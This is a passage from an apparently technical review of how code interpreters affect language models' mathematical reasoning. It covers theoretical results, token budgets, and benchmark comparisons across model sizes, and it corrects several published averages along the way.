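In this formula, γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β is the strength of the reward's effect, and δ caps how far training has already moved the model from its starting point. Wu and colleagues conclude that such solutions stay negligible, but that depends heavily on δ. With τ = 0.0001, δ = 0.01, β = 1 and no exploration, the limit is 0.38, so the formula would let a one-in-10,000 solution become common. ToRL's training also left out the penalty that normally keeps δ small.

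The more useful part of the work describes what an ideal version of this training does. If q(y) is the starting probability of solution y, and R(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the trained probability is proportional to

q(y) × e^(βR(y))

Suppose a model produces one correct solution with probability 0.09, another with probability 0.01, and a wrong one otherwise. With e^β = 9, the probabilities of the correct solutions rise to 0.45 and 0.05. Both are five times as likely as before, and the first is still nine times as likely as the second.

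Such reweighting can matter a great deal in practice. Wu and colleagues report a set of graph-colouring problems on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never succeeded in one attempt but solved 90% within 4,096 attempts. After long reinforcement learning, it solved 88% in one attempt. Ideal reweighting could never lower the chance of at least one success in k attempts, but real training can. In another run that started from the same model, the share of OlympiadBench problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 training steps.

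An interpreter doesn't remove this limit. ToRL could begin without any examples because its starting model already wrote code in some of its attempts.

### The random-oracle theorem

Lin and Xu claim that the interpreter changes the set of solutions that training can draw on. They define empirical support more loosely, as all trajectories, right or wrong, that a model produces with probability at least ε. Their first theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, giving a text-only model a tool keeps every trajectory in its empirical support and adds at least one more.

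To show that it adds something, they imagine a problem whose solution needs a value from a random oracle. This is an idealised black box that answers each new question with m random bits and gives the same bits whenever the question comes up again. A model with access to the oracle can look the value up. A model without access has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p is the probability of a solution y* with the tool and q is its probability without, then

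q(y*) = p(y*) × 2⁻ᵐ

If m = 20 and p(y*) = 0.3, then q(y*) is about 0.0000003. With a threshold of ε = 0.01, y* is in the empirical support of p but not of q.

Lin and Xu argue that a model with an interpreter keeps every solution the text-only model can find, because it can always ignore the tool and write the same text. This proves that the old solutions still have probability above zero, but the theorem requires a probability of at least ε. Suppose that a model without tools finds a certain text solution in 2% of attempts. With an interpreter, it writes code in 90% of attempts, so it finds the text solution in only 0.2%. If ε is 1%, the solution no longer meets the threshold. Lin and Xu's data contain a few losses. In 256 attempts per problem, their trained model with an interpreter solved 15.4% of the Omni-MATH-512 problems that the text-only model missed, and missed 1.8% that the text-only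 model solved.

The theorem holds if we count only correct solutions, as Wu and colleagues do. On an oracle problem with large m, the text-only model then has no solutions above the threshold, and this empty set is a subset of every set. The argument works only because the text-only model has no realistic chance of solving these problems, so the theorem does not guarantee that adding an interpreter does no harm on ordinary competition problems.

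A random oracle is also a poor stand-in for Python. Its answers contain information the model cannot get anywhere else, as the results of a web search might, whereas Python only computes what follows from a program. Lin and Xu mention SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data into 256 bits, as a practical counterpart of the oracle. But SHA-256 is a public procedure, and applying it to a short message takes somewhat more than 2,000 simple operations on 32-bit numbers. A model that got each operation right with probability 0.999 would reach the correct result in roughly one attempt in ten, whereas a guess would be right with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. The factor 2⁻ᵐ no longer applies to anything Python can compute, and the gap depends on the length of the written working and how often the model makes a mistake.

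### What written working can compute

In principle, written working can carry out any computation if it is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, with Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it works by reading and writing symbols one at a time on a tape. Let TIME(t) be the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can settle in about t steps, and CoT(t) the set that a transformer can settle by writing t tokens before it answers. For an input of length n, and ignoring logarithmic factors on the right, they proved that

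TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half means that t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain how in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. For each step, one token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. To find which symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

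Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof covers the form real models use, if the working can be as long as necessary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction that limits every weight to three values and also needs a number of tokens proportional to t. If the length of the working grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little over answering at once.

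In principle, a transformer can work out in text anything that Python can compute, but it needs about one token per step. A program that runs for one second on an ordinary processor takes roughly a billion steps, and no current model could write a billion tokens of working without a mistake.

All these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to trained models a central challenge for the field. There are partial results on learning. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable guarantee for learning parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones) when the model writes out intermediate steps, and a much weaker one when it answers directly.

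### Token budgets

Lin and Xu's second theorem concerns the length of the working. They group trajectories by strategy, meaning the core algorithm used to solve the problem. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has a nonzero probability of producing a trajectory that follows that strategy and uses at most B tokens.

As printed, the theorem is that there exists a problem size n_B such that, for any budget B, the text-only model's feasible support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's. This is false because no single problem size exceeds every budget. In the n² + 1 problem, for example, the list of numbers up to a million takes about 350,000 tokens, so a budget of 400,000 covers it. The proof supports a weaker claim, that for every budget some problem size exceeds it. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, the list no longer fits once it goes past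 about 90,000, and with a million tokens, once it goes past about 2.4 million. A larger budget therefore makes up for some of what an interpreter provides. *MathConstraint* (2026), a benchmark of generated combinatorial problems, likewise describes tool calls and longer reasoning as partly interchangeable.

The claim that code takes a constant number of tokens holds only for problems that are short to state at any size, such as a search over all numbers up to N. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which Python solves with one library call. If the problem statement has to list the million coefficients, however, the tool-using model exceeds any ordinary token budget too.

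Lin and Xu assume that a model reasoning in text has to write out every step, and they illustrate this with examples instead of proving it. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, by Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025), proves bounds of this kind for simplified transformers in which attention picks out only the highest-scoring positions. It shows that the number of written steps needed for problems such as parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, must grow with the input. The paper extends the argument to finding paths in a network. For each position in the string, it draws one point for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", then connects the points according to the bits. A path from the first "even" point to the last one exists exactly when the number of ones is even, so finding paths is at least as hard as parity.

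Even with these repairs, the theorem counts strategies, and a model needs only one that works. In the n² + 1 problem, for example, the formula for evenly spaced numbers makes the long list unnecessary. A problem would be unsolvable in text only if every strategy for solving it that way were too long, and the theorem doesn't show that for any particular problem.

### The missing larger model

Both theorems assume that the underlying model is the same with and without the tool. The equation q = p × 2⁻ᵐ in Lin and Xu's oracle proof depends on this assumption, because two different models would also differ in how likely they were to write the rest of the solution. The budget proof uses the assumption when the tool-using model imitates the text-only one by ignoring its tool.

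Half of the budget argument also applies to a larger text-only model, because a long list is just as long whatever the size of the model that writes it. This supports substitution in the weak sense. The other half doesn't apply, because a larger model may use strategies that the small one would almost never find. The theorems also don't cover a larger model that has its own interpreter. The results on Turing machines don't help compare model sizes either, because one fixed transformer can imitate a universal machine, which runs any program. A larger network therefore has no advantage in that theory.

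A rough calculation with invented figures shows what the theorems leave out. Suppose that solving a problem takes a correct plan and then correct execution. A small model finds the plan with probability 0.6 and makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and a large model finds it with probability 0.8 and makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps. Execution takes 100 or 1,000 steps in text, or five lines of code, and each model has the same error rate per line as per step.

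| Model | Solves, 100 steps | Solves, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small, text only | 22% | under 0.01% |
| Small, with interpreter | 57% | 57% |
| Large, text only | 72% | 29% |
| Large, with interpreter | 80% | 80% |

With 100 steps, the small model with an interpreter still loses to the large model working in text, but with 1,000 steps it wins easily. In both cases it trails the large model with an interpreter by 23 points, nearly all of which come from planning. A longer computation can therefore produce substitution in the weak sense without bringing the small model any closer to substitution in the strong sense.

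The interpreter could narrow the planning gap if its output helped the small model find better plans. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. On one group of hard problems, a 30-billion-parameter model often needed only one tool call, while a 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running and revising its code to solve them reliably. Revising helped little when the models could not run the code.

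## Experiments on the same model with and without the interpreter

The most direct way to measure what an interpreter adds is to run the same model with and without it. This is hard to do fairly, because a model does best under the conditions it trained in. A model that has only ever reasoned in text may write bad code, or none, when it first gets an interpreter, so the test understates what the interpreter could add. Switching off the interpreter in a model trained to use one overstates the gain. The first version of *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* reports a sharp drop in accuracy from such a test. A better design is to train two copies of one starting model on the same problems, one with an interpreter and one in text. Few studies manage this completely, and the size of the reported gain depends a good deal on the design.

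### ToRL's scores

Li and colleagues compared ToRL with other models built on the same Qwen2.5-Math base models. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct is the Qwen developers' finished version, which can work in text or with Python. SimpleRL-Zero is a 7-billion-parameter model that another group trained by reinforcement learning in text. Each model attempted each problem once with greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. Models with an interpreter could call it once per problem.

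| Model | Interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 1.5B | No | 10.0 | 10.0 | 66.0 | 31.0 | 62.5 | 35.9 |
| Instruct, 1.5B | Yes | 13.3 | 13.3 | 73.8 | 41.3 | 55.0 | 39.3 |
| ToRL, 1.5B | Yes | 26.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 44.0 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Instruct, 7B | No | 10.0 | 16.7 | 74.8 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Instruct, 7B | Yes | 26.7 | 16.7 | 78.8 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 |
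| SimpleRL-Zero, 7B | No | 33.3 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| ToRL, 7B | Yes | 43.3 | 30.0 | 82.2 | 49.9 | 75.0 | 56.1 |

Two of these averages differ from the published ones. Li and colleagues print 62.1% for the 7-billion-parameter ToRL, but its five scores average 56.1%. They print 41.3% for the small Instruct model with the interpreter, whose scores average 39.3%. (Its OlympiadBench score is 41.3%, so somebody may have copied the wrong cell.)

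After the corrections, ToRL leads the tool-using Instruct model by 9.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 8.6 points at 7 billion, which is practically equal. The printed leads were 7.2 and 14.7 points, which made the larger model seem to gain twice as much. Both models have an interpreter, so the leads measure the effect of ToRL's training, not what the interpreter adds.

The obvious comparison is with SimpleRL-Zero, which ToRL beat by 10 points on AIME 2024, solving 13 problems to SimpleRL-Zero's 10. The evidence for ToRL is strongest if it solved the same 10 problems and three more. Even then, if neither model were better, each of those three problems would be equally likely to go to either model, and all three would go to the same one a quarter of the time. ToRL's lead of five problems over the tool-using Instruct model is stronger evidence, but on the same assumption chance would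 produce a gap that large one time in 16.

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* retested these models with 16 randomly sampled attempts per problem. ToRL averaged 37.9% on AIME 2024 and 29.2% on AIME 2025, so its single run had slightly overstated its accuracy on AIME 2024. SimpleRL-Zero's AIME 2024 score fell much further, from 33.3% to 18.3%, which left it 19.6 points behind ToRL, nearly twice the gap in the original table. The retest also included a stronger text-only model, Oat-Zero-7B, which trailed ToRL by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and 18.8 on AIME 2025.

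Other groups trained these text-only models with their own recipes, so part of each gap may come from something other than the interpreter. Li and colleagues ran a baseline without the tool, but they report it only as a curve of accuracy during training. On AIME 2024, ToRL scored up to 12 points higher than this baseline at 1.5 billion parameters and up to 14 points higher at 7 billion.

### Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model

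Feng and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment with ReTool. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to use an interpreter and another to reason only in text. The text copy had its own cold start on text solutions, then about 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 400 for the copy with the interpreter. They averaged the results of 32 runs on each benchmark.

On AIME 2024, the text copy scored 40.0% and the copy with the interpreter scored 67.0%, a gain of 27.0 points. On AIME 2025, they scored 36.7% and 49.3%, a gain of 12.6 points. Running a test 32 times averages out the luck of single attempts, but the test still has only 30 problems, and a different 30 can give quite different results. When Hwang and colleagues retested ReTool, they got 65.8% and 56.0%, with margins of error of about 14 points either way.

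The gain also seems to depend on how well the starting model already reasons in text. Feng and colleagues applied ReTool to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model of the same size that had learned long text reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. It reached 72.5% on AIME 2024. They give no text-only score for the model, but DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 gives 72.6% for it in text, before interpreter training. Although the two tests may have used different settings, the interpreter probably added little.

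### Gains at three model sizes

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) covers three sizes of Qwen2.5, starting from the general-purpose base models. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, most of them short contest exams.

At 1.5 billion parameters, models averaged 10.6% after reinforcement learning in text and 17.2% after the same training with up to 20 tool calls, a gain of 6.6 points. At 7 billion, the averages were 18.9% and 31.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. At 32 billion, a text-only model averaged 35.9% and a model trained and tested with up to four calls averaged 38.2%, a gain of 2.3 points. The gain at 32 billion is the least reliable, because the two models trained on different problems and with different algorithms.

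The same paper reports results for 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained in the same way as each other. Reasoning in text under one training recipe, the larger model led by 17.0 points (35.9% against 18.9%). With the interpreter and a different recipe, it led by 6.1 points (38.2% against 32.1%). The interpreter, or the change of recipe, closed about two thirds of the gap. If the result held elsewhere, it would be decent evidence that tools matter more for smaller models, although the smaller model still didn't catch up.

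In two other runs, the models had access to the interpreter but had not learned to use it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the interpreter and then tested with up to four calls seldom wrote code. It averaged 22.7%, 8.3 points below the model trained with the interpreter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model allowed two calls during training also wrote almost no code and averaged 10.3%, no better than the model without an interpreter.

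Raising the call limit soon adds little. The smallest model averaged 16.3% with up to four calls and 17.2% with up to 20. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 38.8% with a fixed limit of two calls, 40.7% with a fixed limit of four, and 42.3% when the limit was raised from two to four during training. These gains amount to about one problem, similar to ToRL's gain from a second call.

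### Giving an interpreter to a model that hasn't trained with one

Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 lost 2.4 points on average over five contest benchmarks when Hwang and colleagues prompted it to use Python without training it further. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also lost 2.4 points, falling from 32.2% to 29.8%. The margins of error on these averages are more than 5 points, so neither fall is conclusive, but both models lost accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The larger model fell by 4.4 points on AIME 2026 and 4.2 on HMMT, and gained 2.0 on BeyondAIME, the hardest set. It scored much higher after training, but the interpreter may not account for all of the gain, because the researchers did not give a text-only copy the same reinforcement learning.

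A model's accuracy can fall when it gets an interpreter even if it never runs code. In *Agent RL Scaling Law*, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from an average of 36.4% to 31.0% when it got an interpreter. The same table lists its code use as zero, so the cause must be the changed prompt or luck. The fall came entirely from AIME 2025, where the model went from six correct answers to none. The average gives the 30 AIME problems the same weight as the 500 in MATH500, so six problems were enough to produce the fall.

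Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers trained to use Python, is usually more accurate with the interpreter. Three papers tested it both ways, and the table gives its accuracy with text alone, then with the interpreter.

| Tested by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10.0 → 26.7 | 16.7 → 16.7 | 74.8 → 78.8 |
| *Agent RL Scaling Law* | 13.3 → 20.0 | 6.7 → 26.7 | 83.2 → 78.0 |
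| *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* | 8.1 → 25.8 | 5.0 → 18.8 | 75.0 → 78.8 |

Reported gains on AIME 2025 for the same released model range from zero to 20 points. The papers disagree on whether the interpreter helps on MATH500, though its 500 problems should give a steadier result. The bottom row is the most reliable for AIME because it averages 16 attempts, while the others are single runs. It shows gains of 17.7 points on AIME 2024 and 13.8 on AIME 2025.

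Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tested larger models, again without extra training. Their benchmark has nine types of task. Two are mathematical (numerical calculation and school competition puzzles), and the rest range from Sudoku and Boolean logic to physics. They compared reasoning in text only, writing one program whose output is the answer, and calling the interpreter several times through the model's built-in tool format.

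| Model | Text only | One program | Several calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 43.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 45.8 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 55.3 |

Here the largest Qwen model gained the most from the interpreter. It led the 8-billion-parameter model by 8.2 points with text reasoning alone and by 20.0 points with several interpreter calls. On the two mathematical task types, several calls raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.9 and 2.0 points and the largest model's by 13.9 and 11.0 points. In *Agent RL Scaling Law*, by contrast, the interpreter narrowed the gap between model sizes.

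Training could explain the disagreement. Models of every size in *Agent RL Scaling Law* were trained with the interpreter, while Zhao and colleagues used released models as they were, and a larger model may be better at using a tool without such training. The large model also had unusual room to improve. Its text-only scores on Boolean logic (54.8%) and everyday logic puzzles (53.3%) were well below those of the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family (75.8% and 63.6%). A larger model would normally score higher, which suggests that something was holding it back in text. Both explanations are guesses, and the result still counts against the expectation that an interpreter levels out differences in size.

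In the same experiments, physics scores fell by 4 to 24 points for all four models when they could make several tool calls. Zhao and colleagues also compared the answers problem by problem and found that tool use turned a notable share of every model's correct answers into wrong ones.

Released models do sometimes benefit from an interpreter. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 37 reasoning and planning tasks, mostly outside mathematics. It scored 58.6% with text alone and 70.9% with OpenAI's code interpreter.

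### Up to 256 attempts per problem

Lin and Xu tested whether an interpreter only makes Qwen3-8B more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If so, the text-only model would catch up given enough attempts. They trained the model on 10,000 competition problems to use an interpreter, then had it attempt each test problem up to 256 times. The table gives pass@k for the text-only model, then for the model with the interpreter.

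| Attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 / 78.3 | 51.8 / 68.4 | 35.9 / 51.3 |
| 8 | 80.5 / 88.3 | 72.6 / 87.9 | 51.5 / 68.7 |
| 256 | 90.0 / 96.7 | 86.7 / 96.7 | 68.4 / 82.0 |

The text-only model never caught up with the model using the interpreter at the same number of attempts. At 256 attempts, it came within two problems on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025. On the 512 harder problems, the gap shrank only from 15.4 points to 13.7.

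On the harder set, eight attempts in text did about as well as one with the interpreter (51.5% against 51.3%), and 256 in text did about as well as eight with it. Extra attempts can therefore stand in for an interpreter, but the number needed grows quickly. They also help less in practice than in this table, because someone still has to pick out the right answer.

The comparison has a flaw. Lin and Xu trained a text-only copy with the same amount of reinforcement learning, but they mention it only in connection with the learning curves. In the pass@k results, they describe the model with the interpreter as trained by reinforcement learning and the other simply as Qwen3-8B. If the text-only model in those results is the untrained original, as the labels suggest, the gaps combine the effects of the interpreter and the training.

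This probably matters more for one attempt than for 256. Reinforcement learning usually improves the first attempt, but in the OlympiadBench experiment by Wu and colleagues it lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. On that evidence, a text-only copy with equal training would do better than the original on the first attempt but perhaps no better after 256, and the gap at 256 would remain.

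*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* tests a model that has an interpreter but no reinforcement learning, a comparison Lin and Xu left out. When prompted to write code and given many attempts per problem, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B matched or overtook the version trained with the interpreter. Both did much better than the models working in text. Access to Python therefore widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve, and the training made it solve them more often. It is again unclear whether the trained text-only model had equal training. The earlier version of the paper describes it as the tool-trained model with execution switched off, while the version published in 2026 describes it as trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in text.

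### Which problems benefit

If the interpreter were only a calculator, it would help only on problems that come down to computation. Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each of the 512 hard problems from 1 to 5 by how far a standard algorithm would solve it. A 5 means the problem statement practically specifies a textbook algorithm, a 3 means computation works only after a significant mathematical insight, and a 1 means the problem is abstract and no computation would settle it.

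The interpreter helped most on problems rated 4 or 5, but on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with the interpreter was still about 9 points ahead after 256 attempts. This is some of the best evidence that an interpreter does more than arithmetic. A plausible mechanism is that the model can test a conjecture numerically before trying to argue for it. However, the evidence relies on one model's ratings and on the comparison that may mix in the effect of training. A problem that looks abstract from its official solution may also have a numerical shortcut, as contest problems with a single number as the answer often do.

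The breakdown by subject in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* is less encouraging. On AIME 2024 and OlymMATH, another olympiad-level benchmark, the interpreter brought large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but hardly any in geometry, even after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the difficulty in geometry is usually setting up the figure correctly rather than calculating, and running code is little use if the setup is wrong. This result doesn't contradict the 9 points, because a geometry problem can involve heavy calculation and an abstract problem need not be geometry. But it means that the average gain on a benchmark depends on its mix of subjects.

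### How much the text-only model may write

Text-only scores also depend on how many tokens the model may write, and this limit can matter as much as the interpreter. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* limits Qwen3-8B to 10,000 tokens and reports 44.6% on AIME 2024 and 32.5% on AIME 2025. Lin and Xu allowed about 16,000 tokens, and their text-only Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% and 51.8%. Scores were about 19 points higher with the larger limit in both years, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. By comparison, the interpreter added 15.0 and 16.6 points on a single attempt.

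The study that set the 10,000-token limit aimed to show that an interpreter reduces how much text a model needs to generate. Its 7-billion-parameter model with an interpreter averaged 34.4% over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlymMATH, with solutions averaging 1,726 tokens. Qwen3-8B averaged 33.0% with 9,705 tokens. The model with the interpreter therefore reached similar accuracy with less than a fifth of the tokens.

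The third model in that comparison gave the opposite result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, like the interpreter model, but learned long text reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Without an interpreter, it averaged 44.7% and used 13,831 tokens per solution, making it about 10 points more accurate than the interpreter model, with solutions eight times as long. A study that limits the text-only model to short solutions will therefore make the interpreter look better than it would against a model free to write at length.

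Models can also do worse with an interpreter when the token limit is very small. According to Zhao and colleagues, models did slightly worse with tools than without them when they had less than about 8,000 tokens, because calling the tool and reading its output used some of those tokens. Above that limit, models did better with tools, and the advantage grew as the limit rose to 32,000 tokens. The theoretical advantage of code under a tight token limit applies only to problems where code can replace a long list of steps.

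### The wording of the prompt

Most of these studies used one wording per question. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six open models on questions in five subjects, with five wordings of each question. One example asks how many heavy atoms a molecule contains. Under four wordings, Qwen3-8B called a tool that counts them and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which puts the molecule before the question, it counted in prose instead of calling the tool, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong.

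The spread measures how much the wording affects a comparison between two models. It is the largest difference in their accuracy under any wording minus the smallest. If one model leads by 5 points under one wording and trails by 4 under another, the spread is 9 points. In the molecule questions, the median spread was 17 points when the models had to call the tools themselves and 2 points when the prompt included the tool's result.

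The mathematics test used 336 MATH500 problems with plain numerical answers. The tools were a calculator and an equation solver, so the models could not write loops or search through cases. In a control run, every tool call returned "no information". Accuracy in the table is the average over the five wordings.

| Model | Text reasoning | Working tools | Tools that return nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
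| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 82 | 79 |
| Phi-4 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 77 | 68 | 65 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80 | 64 | 65 |

Four of the six models did worse with tools. The last column helps explain why. The scores of Phi-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell about as much with useless tools as with working ones, so the information from the tools can't have caused the drop. The format caused it, through its tool instructions, call syntax and length limits. Solutions in this test were limited to 1,536 tokens, which is very little. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10 points higher with working tools than with useless ones, but that made up for less than a third of what it had lost because of the format.

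In mathematics, tools widened the spread between wordings for five of the 15 pairs of models and narrowed it for none, though Modrzejewski and Radzikowski treat these counts as exploratory. Changes in how often the models called a tool accounted for only about 7% of the movement, compared with 94% in the molecule questions, probably because a calculator rarely answers a competition problem outright. The results could be quite different with a full Python interpreter and a model trained to use it. Still, the 2.4-point falls that Hwang and colleagues measured came from prompting models to use Python without training them to do so, and another prompt might well have produced a rise.

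### o3 and o4-mini

The strongest models of early 2025 also gained from an interpreter. In OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of o3 and o4-mini, access to Python raised o3's score on AIME 2025 from 88.9% to 98.4% and o4-mini's from 92.7% to 99.5%. OpenAI had trained both models to use tools, so their scores without Python may be lower than the same amount of text-only training would have produced.

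These gains are smaller in percentage points than ToRL's or ReTool's, but a model that starts at 92.7% can gain at most 7.3 points. The interpreter removed about 86% of o3's errors and 93% of o4-mini's, while ReTool's interpreter removed 45% of the errors that its text-only copy made on AIME 2024. A program could apparently have prevented many of the mistakes that strong models still made on AIME in 2025.

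AIME scores have had little room to rise since then. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, which anyone can download, both score 99.2% on AIME 2025.

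## Small models with an interpreter against larger models without one

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly reported that a small model with an interpreter matches or beats a much larger model without one. Most of the published scores are accurate, but such a comparison changes the model's size, its access to Python and usually its training all at once, so readers can't tell how much the interpreter contributed. Measuring that requires scores for the small model without the interpreter and the large model with it. The large model's score with an interpreter also determines whether the small model can replace the large one in the strong sense.

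### The claim from 2022 to 2025

In one of the earliest comparisons of this kind, Gao and colleagues tested Codex with Python on GSM8K against PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that reasoned in written steps. Codex scored 72.0% and beat PaLM by 15 points, which puts PaLM at about 57%. But Codex was already almost 9 points ahead when it reasoned in written steps too, and Python added only 6.4 points. It is also unclear whether Codex was a small model, because OpenAI did not publish the size of the version that Gao and colleagues used. They did not have PaLM write programs, which a test of the strong sense would have required.

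Codex had trained on a lot of code, which mattered for using an interpreter. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an open model built for programming, whose base version scored 21.5% on GSM8K when Python ran its programs and 8.4% when it reasoned in written steps. Two general-purpose LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, did slightly better with written steps than with Python, and an interpreter was little use to small models that couldn't write decent code.

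*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model of about 7 billion parameters to call tools such as a calculator while it wrote. The paper described the model as "often competitive with much larger models", the largest of which was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools. On three collections of simple word problems (SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS), Toolformer scored 29.4%, 40.4% and 44.0%, according to a table by Gou and colleagues. The same table gives 38.0%, 50.7% and 60.9% for LLaMA-2-7B, a model of about the same size that came out five months later and had no tools. LLaMA-2 had the advantage of worked examples in its prompt. Still, a few months of progress in training seem to have helped at least as much as the calculator, so it is risky to credit tools with a small model's lead over an older large one.

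Gou and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model ToRA-Code-7B scored 44.6% on the MATH benchmark. WizardMath-70B, then the best open model on that benchmark, scored 22.7%. They built ToRA-Code-7B from CodeLLaMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with extra training on code. The 7B ToRA model built from plain LLaMA-2 scored 40.1%, still 17 points ahead of WizardMath-70B. On the easier GSM8K, WizardMath-70B led ToRA-Code-7B by 81.6% to 72.6%.

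Python alone can't explain ToRA's lead over WizardMath on MATH. LLaMA-2-70B, with no mathematical training, scored 14.4% in written steps and 18.3% when it wrote programs, a gain of only 3.9 points. ToRA had also learned from solutions by GPT-4, whereas WizardMath had learned from data produced with ChatGPT, a weaker model. When Gou and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model the same training and interpreter as ToRA's plain 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 49.7% on MATH and 84.3% on GSM8K, 9.6 and 15.5 points more than the smaller model.

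Their 34-billion-parameter model came closer to the strong sense. It scored 50.8% on MATH, while GPT-4 scored 42.5% when it reasoned in written steps and 51.8% when it wrote programs. GPT-4 is presumably much larger, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size. Averaged over all the benchmarks in the study, however, GPT-4 with programs led by 86.4% to 74.8%.

In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of one model family with and without an interpreter, providing all the scores missing from the earlier comparisons. They report that the 7-billion-parameter model with Python matches the 72-billion-parameter model. The table averages their results over seven English benchmarks and three Chinese ones.

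| Model | English, text only | English, with Python | Chinese, text only | Chinese, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 57.0 | 60.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 67.4 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 68.2 | 72.6 | 80.7 | 79.9 |

(Three of these averages differ from the published ones, which are 56.9, 62.9 and 82.7, because the individual scores do not add up to the printed figures.)

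The claim is roughly right for the English benchmarks, where the small model with Python averaged within 0.8 points of the large one without it. The small model led by 6.6 points on OlympiadBench and 6.5 on a set of college problems, but trailed on the other five benchmarks, including by 10.7 points on multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. On the Chinese benchmarks, it trailed by 4.5 points, and Python slightly lowered scores at every model size.

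In English, the 72-billion-parameter model led the smaller one by 4.9 points when both used text alone and by 5.2 points when both used Python. Python added about 4 points at each size, so the gap barely changed. This is consistent with Python removing a similar share of calculation errors at each size without affecting the larger model's other advantages.

Extra attempts helped the small model catch up. Yang and colleagues had each model answer eight times and used a reward model, a separate network trained to score solutions, to pick the best answer. The 7-billion-parameter model with Python then averaged 73.7% in English, compared with 72.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model with Python in one attempt and 76.8% in eight. The small model may still have depended on a large network to choose its answers, since the previous generation's reward model came from a 72-billion-parameter model.

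### ToRL and the 32-billion-parameter models

Li and colleagues describe ToRL's 43.3% on AIME 2024 as comparable to some 32-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning. They give no scores for these models, but they cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), in which Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B to reason in text. Hu and colleagues report that their model beat one DeepSeek had also trained from Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's R1 report gives the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 as 47.0%.

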